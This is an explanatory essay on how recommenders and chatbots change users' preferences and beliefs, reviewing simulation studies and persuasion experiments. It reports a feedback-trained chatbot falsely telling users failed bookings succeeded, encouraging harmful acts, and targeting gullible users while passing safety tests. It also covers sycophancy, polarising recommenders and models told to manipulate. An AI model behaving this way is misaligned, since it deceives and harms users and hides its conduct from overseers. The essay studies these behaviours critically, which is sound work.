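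Analysing how a system changes the people it predicts requires distinguishing between observing something and causing it. Shmueli and Tafti do this with the do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose 80% of the customers who get a reminder email buy the product. Statisticians write this as P(buy | reminder) = 0.8. The figure may be high only because the shop sends reminders to people who were already keen. P(buy | do(reminder)) is the chance of a purchase when the shop sends reminders to customers whether or not they were already keen, and it might be only 0.65.

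Let x stand for what the platform knows about a person, y for what she does, and do(B) for a deliberate change in the platform's own behaviour. Without steering, the expected squared error of a prediction is

σ² + Bias² + Variance

Here σ² is noise, the part of people's behaviour that x can't predict. Bias is how people with features x behave on average, minus what the model predicts for them on average. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the developers trained the model on a different sample. With steering, the error becomes

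σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Variance

where σ̃² is the noise that remains under steering. CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is how much the steering changes the average behaviour of people with features x, or E[y | do(B), x] − E[y | x]. The platform can cancel the model's bias by making CATE equal to −Bias. It can also reduce the error by making people's behaviour less varied.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 similar customers a 90% chance of buying a blender, when the true chance is 60%. The bias is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. If the shop prompts the customers until 90% of them buy, the average effect of the prompts (the CATE) is 0.3, and the bias disappears. Some error remains, because nobody can tell in advance which 100 customers won't buy. Shmueli and Tafti derive their formula for continuous outcomes and leave yes-or-no outcomes to later research, but the error here can be calculated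 directly. Counting a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0, and ignoring the model's variance, the expected squared error per customer falls from 0.33 to 0.09. If the prompts got all 1,000 people to buy, the error would fall further, to 0.01, even though 90% would then be too low a forecast. A platform can therefore improve its measured accuracy by making people behave more alike, without the model gaining any information about them.

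Anyone who buys a platform's predictions would struggle to notice that the platform is steering the people it predicts. In an A/B test, which randomly splits people into two groups and treats each differently, the steered people would end up in both groups, and the effect of the steering would cancel out. The buyer might find out only when the predictions fail on people whom the platform isn't steering.

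Shmueli and Tafti don't claim to have evidence that any platform has done this. The scheme would also require a company to hold its predictions fixed and then reward its software for changing people's behaviour to match them, which would be odd. Recommender systems are typically rewarded for engagement, such as clicks and likes. So Zuboff's account of selling predictions may explain less than the simpler fact that software can get more clicks from some kinds of people than from others.

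### Why it can pay to change the user

Suppose Ruth's app can show her either balanced videos or sensational ones. Balanced videos get 0.6 clicks every round. Sensational videos get only 0.5 in the first round, because she doesn't much like them yet. But watching them changes her, and they get 0.9 in each later round. Balanced videos get more clicks over one round (0.6 to 0.5), but sensational videos get more over two rounds (1.4 to 1.2) and over ten (8.6 to 6.0).

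Ruth's app therefore has an influence incentive, like the one in Helen's health app. Its objective doesn't mention Ruth's preferences, but counting clicks over more than one round is enough to create the incentive. Developers often reduce the weight of later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor for each round of delay, but that doesn't help much here. If Ruth keeps using the app indefinitely, showing sensational videos still earns a higher total reward whenever the discount factor is above one quarter.

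Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding strategies like this. The software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and settles on those that bring the most reward over time. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned in 2019 that software designed to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises a slightly earlier account by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, who modelled recommenders as agents whose reward depends on what a user does. They warned of feedback loops in which the user's clicks train the software, the software's choices shape her next clicks, and she moves further from what benefits her.

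Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the incentive with a causal diagram like the one for Helen's app. They argue that the diagram must include the interests behind a user's clicks, because different interests can lead to the same clicks. Two students might click the same articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. They call it user tampering when a system raises its reward by changing a user's interests.

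They also distinguish being able to learn user tampering from doing it. Tampering is learnable if a system can raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests. A system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations never affected preferences. Probably every recommender changes its users a little, and this comparison shows whether that change helps explain what the system recommends or is only a by-product.

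### What recommenders learned in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which software made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each time picking an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation had five types of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Based on studies of social media, the researchers designed the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more attached to their own side.

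A standard method called Q-learning found a strategy that exploited this. For most of the first quarter of the session, the software tested left-leaning users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and it used the same strategy on types of user not included in its training. It gave the centrist user what he already liked, since nothing it showed him could polarise him.

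Oddly, the polarising strategy earned a similar reward to a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training still kept arriving at the polarising strategy. But it is also somewhat encouraging, because if tampering gains so little, a platform could give it up and lose very little.

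In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a different way for preferences to change. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that were more convenient to hold given what the recommender showed them. Their choices were also less random in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pulled users far from where they started and gathered them in one region. Another, trained only for immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. If the circle stood for political opinion, the long-term recommender would have moved a whole population to one position because people who hold it are easier to keep engaged.

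### Chatbots that learn from ratings

Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings create a similar incentive. The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found this preference in a set of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic, where people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model fitted to such judgements will tend to score agreement more highly. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Shapira and colleagues worked out formally how training then makes the problem worse. If the chatbot's agreeable answers already tend to earn high rewards, training produces more of them.

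A sycophantic chatbot caters to what its users already think, which is different from changing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that the same kind of training can produce both behaviours. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot its developers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further to earn thumbs-up ratings from other language models playing the users.

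Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these users rewarded encouragement. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, the chatbot left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. This last case is the clearest example of an incentive to influence users, because those who went ahead had a good time and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The researchers admit that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

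Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or overly dependent on it, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from those of the original chatbot, so a company that looked only at such averages would not notice the problem.

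A milder problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

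OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was a weak check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval.

### Which preferences should count

Whether a recommender or chatbot has served someone well depends on which of her preferences we judge it by: the ones she had before using it, the ones she has now, or the ones she would have under better conditions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice matters a great deal and that none of the obvious options works in every case.

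In standard reinforcement learning, a single reward function R scores every step, and the system maximises the expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times, and someone has to decide which θ to use.

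In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob would currently rate being shown them at −100, but he would rate it at 100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over many rounds. If there are more than two rounds, its best strategy is always to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later ratings of 100 outweigh the first −100.

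Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he starts out sensible. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if a patient begins by endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, a therapy chatbot scored the same way would keep encouraging them after he might have come to question them.

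Another possible standard is what Bob would want if he were fully informed. Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar one in 2022, when they defined natural preference change as the change people would undergo if they could take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers used simulated users who saw random recommendations. This removes the recommender's influence, but random videos aren't neutral either. If half the people who make videos talk about getting rich, then half of Ruth's random feed will be about getting rich.

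The 2024 paper compares eight ways to define success when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system's best action in many settings is to do nothing. They also point out that it may not be possible to determine which influence is legitimate from the mathematics alone. Suppose the −100 comes from a boy who hates his first piano lessons, and the 100 from the musician he becomes. Most of us would be glad that someone pushed him, even though the numbers are the same as Bob's.

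An engineer therefore cannot work out whose judgement to follow by refining the formula. The endorsement and history tests for authenticity had the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without any theory to help friends whose preferences change. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to order her some. A good friend would probably remind her of what she had said and then let her decide. That may not be optimal under any of the eight definitions, but Alice would have little reason to object.

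### Looking only at the next click

Sensational videos beat balanced ones only over two or more rounds, so the simplest remedy is to reward Ruth's app only for the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this is harder to arrange than it sounds. According to the paper, a short horizon may hide a system's incentive to influence people without removing it, and an apparently harmless change in the training method can then reveal it.

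The researchers tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the present round should never cooperate, and with basic training the programs almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate scored well because of the delayed benefit, so their copies spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each program still learned only from its immediate reward.

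One short-sighted method, Q-learning, failed in some runs without population-based training. In three of five runs, the program settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it wrongly credited that reward to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommender only had to predict clicks. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but also made the users' interests drift faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. This suggests that a weak system may look safe because it isn't good enough to benefit from changing people.

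Short horizons also have drawbacks when they work. A recommender that counts only the next click isn't rewarded for introducing Ruth to music that takes a few listens to enjoy. It may still change her by accident, as the short-sighted recommender did to users in the 2022 simulation. Flattery is usually rewarded immediately, so a short horizon doesn't discourage it. Williams and colleagues got their results with conversations of only one or two exchanges.

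*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's initial statement about the withdrawn update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could well reduce flattery, since people who act on flattering advice often regret it. But long horizons also made sensational videos worthwhile for Ruth's app, and a chatbot could keep its users highly satisfied in the long term by making them depend on it. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, though they suspect this was only because their training became unstable.

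### Penalising the change

A developer can instead keep the long horizon and penalise the system for changing people. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2022 simulation by rewarding the recommender for choosing items that would also suit users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows the total engagement value of each recommender's choices, measured first by users' preferences at the time and then by these two other sets of preferences.

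| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best when judged by what users like now, and worst by either of the other measures. Its users were happily choosing things they would have considered worthless at the start. The penalty largely fixes this, but it lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on advertising would not. Compared with the recommender that optimises only for immediate engagement, the loss is about 8%, which seems much easier to accept.

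A real company can't see its users' preferences, so it would have to estimate them from past clicks. This worked well in the simulation, where the penalised recommender's three scores added up to 15.52 when it was trained on a model of users estimated this way, against 16.05 with full access to the simulated users. But the estimate relied on knowing roughly how users choose between items, and real people's preferences change for many more reasons than simulated ones do.

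The penalty also applies to good changes and bad ones alike. If Ruth's app had got her interested in her town's history, and random videos would not have, that would count against the app in the same way as her new interest in money. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. That may be reasonable for political opinions, where we have good reason to want software to leave people alone, but less so for a language course.

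### Removing the incentive

It would be better if changing the user earned the system nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss one way to do this, by building a separate model of Ruth's preferences and rewarding the app for the clicks this model predicts, whatever she actually clicks. But if she became interested in politics through a friend, the app would go on serving her old tastes. To avoid that, the model would need to include the changes she would have gone through without the app, so the developers would again have to decide what counts as natural change. Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why several other fixes from research on reward tampering, where a system interferes with its own reward function, don't work for recommenders. Those fixes assume that the system's observations reveal nothing about the hidden quantity it might tamper with, but a recommender has to learn about users from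 their clicks.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program would get the benefits of its influence. This mostly stopped the cooperation in the game, although programs in small populations still sometimes cooperated as much as 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in the simulated news service.

With chatbots, developers can target a particular behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a form of training that prevents a chatbot from agreeing with users' stated views more than it did before. Among the chatbots that meet this condition, the method picks the one whose answers are statistically closest to those from ordinary training, so it should keep as much as possible of what users value in that training. This seems a sensible fix for sycophancy, but it only covers agreement.

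Experiments by Williams and colleagues show why such a narrow fix may not be enough. The researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety training data didn't greatly reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so developers could easily have concluded that they had solved the problem.

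*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking people which of two answers is better makes it hard to tell better answers from more agreeable ones. That is probably too strong, since raters who have time to check the facts can often tell the two apart. But nobody can fact-check whether Ruth is better off wanting money, so careful raters would do much more to prevent false answers than to prevent changes in people's values.

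### How much simulated users can show

Most of the users in these experiments were computer programs, and the researchers decided how those users would change. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed theirs to become polarised. Krueger and colleagues say they built the drift into their news service. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a reinforcement-learning recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that not all real settings are like that. These experiments do not show that real recommenders have radicalised people.

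The simulations support the narrower claim that if users can change in ways that raise a system's reward, ordinary training can find those ways without anyone intending it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the software learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles first, though nobody programmed it to. Finding out whether real users can change in such ways requires other kinds of evidence.

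Williams and colleagues similarly reply that their result needs only a small minority of people who reward harmful answers, and that it is hard to believe no such people exist. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead chatbots to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's withdrawn update adds some evidence from real use. It shows that a company can release a flattering chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lastingly changed anyone in the few days it was available.

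*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform, which studied a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. Engagement rose and stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers argue that persuasion and novelty alone can't explain the lasting increase, based on several patterns in the data, including which categories gained space in people's feeds.

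So the feedback loop does operate with real people, but the experiment doesn't settle whether the platform changed what they wanted or only discovered it. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to identify latent preferences, meaning tastes people already have but haven't had a chance to show. Ruth, too, might have wanted money all along.

Real people may also resist more than simulated ones. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting, and it cites surveys showing that people make strategic choices about what they consume. It also draws on the idea that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If that is generally true, cutting down on recommended content should let people recover their earlier preferences. This would help users who notice the recommender's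 influence, but Ruth thinks she has grown up, so she has no reason to cut down.

A more direct test would randomly assign consenting users to a normal recommender or to one whose developers had penalised changes in users' preferences. After a few months, everyone would get the same untailored feed, and researchers would later ask participants what they value and how they spend their time. Kasirzadeh and Evans rightly note that experiments on actual users would raise ethical questions, but platforms already run randomised tests routinely, usually to learn what keeps users clicking.

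## How far AI systems change beliefs and behaviour in experiments

Persuasion experiments measure how much AI systems change people's opinions. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the government should own the railways", on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them either to chat with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, or to a control group that chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar at the start. The effect is the average final rating in the AI group minus the average in the control group.

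### What a 12-point shift means

Suppose the average final rating is 57 among people who talked to the AI and 45 in the control group. The difference of 12 percentage points is the change in the average rating, not the share of people the AI converted. If everyone would have given a rating of 45 without the AI, and it moved each of them up by 12 points, it turned all of them from mild opponents into mild supporters. If it had instead moved everyone from 20 to 32, they would all still be opponents. An average of 12 points could also come from one person in five moving 60 points while the rest stayed where they were.

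In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted how many participants changed sides. Of those who initially opposed the position and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it, although the AI's average effect was only about 13 points. But 24–34% of initial opponents who talked to a human persuader also changed sides, and some opponents probably started close to the middle, where a small shift is enough to change sides.

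### Arguments and writing suggestions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after the first experiment, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

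Conspiracy theories are a harder test than housing or railways, because many people hold their opinions on those subjects loosely. In a 2024 experiment with 2,190 participants, Costello, Pennycook and Rand instructed GPT-4 to argue against a conspiracy theory. Three exchanges with the model lowered belief in the theory by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a patient person with the same facts would have done as well. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

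In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested a less obvious kind of influence than the arguments shown to participants in these experiments. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The control group wrote unaided. Everyone else had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue the text. The researchers had set it to favour one side without telling the participants.

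In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. This ten-point difference is in the share of people, whereas the shifts above are in average ratings. The assistant that criticised social media had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the assistant offered. Few of them noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

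The survey came in the same session, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the slant strong. A control group with a neutral assistant would have been better, but the mere presence of an assistant can't explain why opposite slants moved people in opposite directions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies how people write with AI, cites this experiment and one other as evidence that slanted models can change minds on a range of social issues, but adds that researchers still lack a detailed picture of how this happens.

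### AI against expert human persuaders

Doing better than no argument at all is a low standard for an AI, so in the 2026 experiments Hackenburg and colleagues compared models from four companies with human persuaders, in typed conversations about ten UK policies. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The audience totalled 6,923 people, including those in a later fundraising test, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

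The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance.

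Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed made much more difference, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made roughly five. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a typed conversation. The experiment doesn't show that it has better judgement about what to say.

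People can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether they would donate money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

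This result is impressive, but £1 is not much to give away, and people could not see or hear the canvassers. The AI and the canvassers were also both strangers to the people they were persuading. People may respond quite differently to someone they know, such as a sister asking them to sponsor a charity run.

### What makes an AI persuasive

A company first trains a language model on huge amounts of text, which takes most of the computing power. It then trains the model further to behave in a certain way (post-training), and whoever uses the model can add instructions. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues varied all three and used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the AI's factual claims. On a sample of these claims, the checking model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

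| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the initial training | +1.59 | Higher, among models with the same post-training |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.50 | About 13 points fewer accurate claims |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.32 for open models | About 2 points fewer accurate claims |
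| Training on transcripts of successful persuasion | +0.26, which could be chance | About 5 points more accurate claims |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 10–16 points fewer accurate claims, in the most persuasive models |

Bigger models are more persuasive, but the difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the 3.19-point gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore not remain limited to a few rich companies.

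Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Giving the AI information about participants, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. But the AI had far less information about them than Ruth's video app has about her after a year. Other researchers have found larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

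Talking to the AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. It's less clear that longer conversations are more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people's conversations with the slowed-down AI had as many turns as those with the normal one, but the slowed-down AI still lost a good part of its effect. Conversation probably helps partly because it lets the AI make more claims.

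The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion in both sets of experiments. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, slowing the AI down reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The average number of claims that year accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of human and AI persuaders, but there were only 13 groups, and they also differed in other ways.

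### Whether persuasive AI is less accurate

In 2025 experiments, most changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all set-ups.

The evidence suggests that the AI did not persuade people by making things up. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Set-ups with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The false claims probably arose because a model told to produce as many facts as possible runs out of good ones.

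A developer could perhaps build a model that is both persuasive and accurate. Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But true and false claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, so a developer who trains only for persuasion has no reason to remove the false ones.

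### Investments, donations and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a model told to use manipulative tactics with one given only a covert goal, in experiments that included decisions about money and health. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with participants in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the results measure only how much more a conversation influenced people than the cards did, which understates the conversation's total influence.

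In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, while receiving arguments for one of the two from the AI or from cards. Among people who had preferred the other fund, 35% of those who read the cards changed their preference, compared with 62% of those whose AI had only a covert goal and 65% of those whose AI had manipulative instructions. Participants could then stake a small bonus on the plan they had chosen, and 52% of the card group did so, compared with 60% and 62% of the two AI groups.

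Akbulut and colleagues report such differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. If the share of people who change their minds rises from 35% to 65%, the number who do so has not quite doubled, but the odds ratio is about 3.4.

The AI had less effect on public policy and health. On public policy, 46% of opponents changed their minds after talking to the AI with only a covert goal, against 31% after reading the cards, but the share of participants who donated to a related campaign rose only from 12% to 15%, which could be chance. In the health task, people chose between two invented supplements, and about one in ten gave up part of a bonus for a trial pack, whether they had talked to the AI or read the cards. The AI with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference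 people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the AI more repetitive on health.

When the topic was public policy, instructing the AI to be manipulative raised the share of replies with at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the AI significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt the sources around them were associated with more.

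These results fit with other research from 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a preprint by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases, and a preprint of their own as evidence that it can get people to sign petitions. The finance result deserves some caution, though, because staking a bonus shows that someone trusts her plan, and a conversation about investing may make people more confident in any plan, including a good one.

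### Why effects may be smaller outside experiments

Researchers pay participants for their attention. In the 2026 experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing rail policy with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign got 2% of voters to do it, an effect of 12.9 points would move the average opinion across all voters by about a quarter of a point. AI has mostly made messages cheaper to write, but getting people to see a message is often harder than writing it.

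The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. For the imaginary campaign above, the quarter of a point would have shrunk to about 0.04. When participants in the fundraising test received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

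Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments. A participant who spends 15 minutes with an AI that argues for one position has nobody to point out what it left out. In an election, she would also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns, which may have equally capable AI. Much of the effect could then cancel out. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies behind the models might still gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

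A changed opinion does not always lead to changed behaviour. In earlier work on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. The results of Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments look similar, since many more people changed their views than gave money.

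These results make it unlikely that a campaign could transform public opinion by using chatbots to approach strangers. They are much less reassuring about the assistants people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them already have an audience. A slant in a popular assistant could reach the same person every day for years. The effect of a single conversation has mostly faded after ten months, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase it. People also seem unlikely to discount what a chatbot says just because it is a machine, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

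An AI's influence should sometimes be compared with that of the source it replaces, rather than with no persuasion at all. If an AI replaces a misleading leaflet, it may leave people better informed than the leaflet would have, even if a fifth of the AI's claims are wrong. How often this happens is unknown.

### Whether people who change their minds lose autonomy

Changing one's mind for good reasons does not reduce autonomy, and someone who never did so would be worse at governing herself. A fair amount of the evidence is consistent with people changing their minds in this way. In the 2025 experiments, the AI was more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Personal information about the participants added little. In 2026, people who talked to the AI at full speed said they had learned more, and rated its arguments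 as stronger, than people who talked to the slowed-down version. If Ruth changed her mind about the railways because an AI told her something true and relevant that she hadn't known, she would have no grounds for complaint.

But rational persuasion requires honest reasons that a person can weigh, and nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes while also typing replies. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. A person can reason well from false evidence, but her conclusions then depend on whoever supplied it.

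Whether this kind of persuasion is manipulative depends partly on why more claims persuade people more, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. But they may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The content of the claims would then hardly matter, and the AI would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is much like what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, at least if people didn't realise it was happening.

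Researchers could test whether a shift in opinion was the result of manipulation by telling participants afterwards which claims were false and what instructions the AI had, then asking for their opinion again. This is close to Christman's test for authenticity. It would be hard to call the AI's influence manipulation if most of the shift remained, but if the shift disappeared, participants would have good reason to resent the conversation.

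Even then, the experiments would provide little evidence about changes like Ruth's. They measure opinions on a policy or a choice between two funds, and someone can be wrong about either while her values remain her own. None of them tracks whether people come to care about different things over a year.

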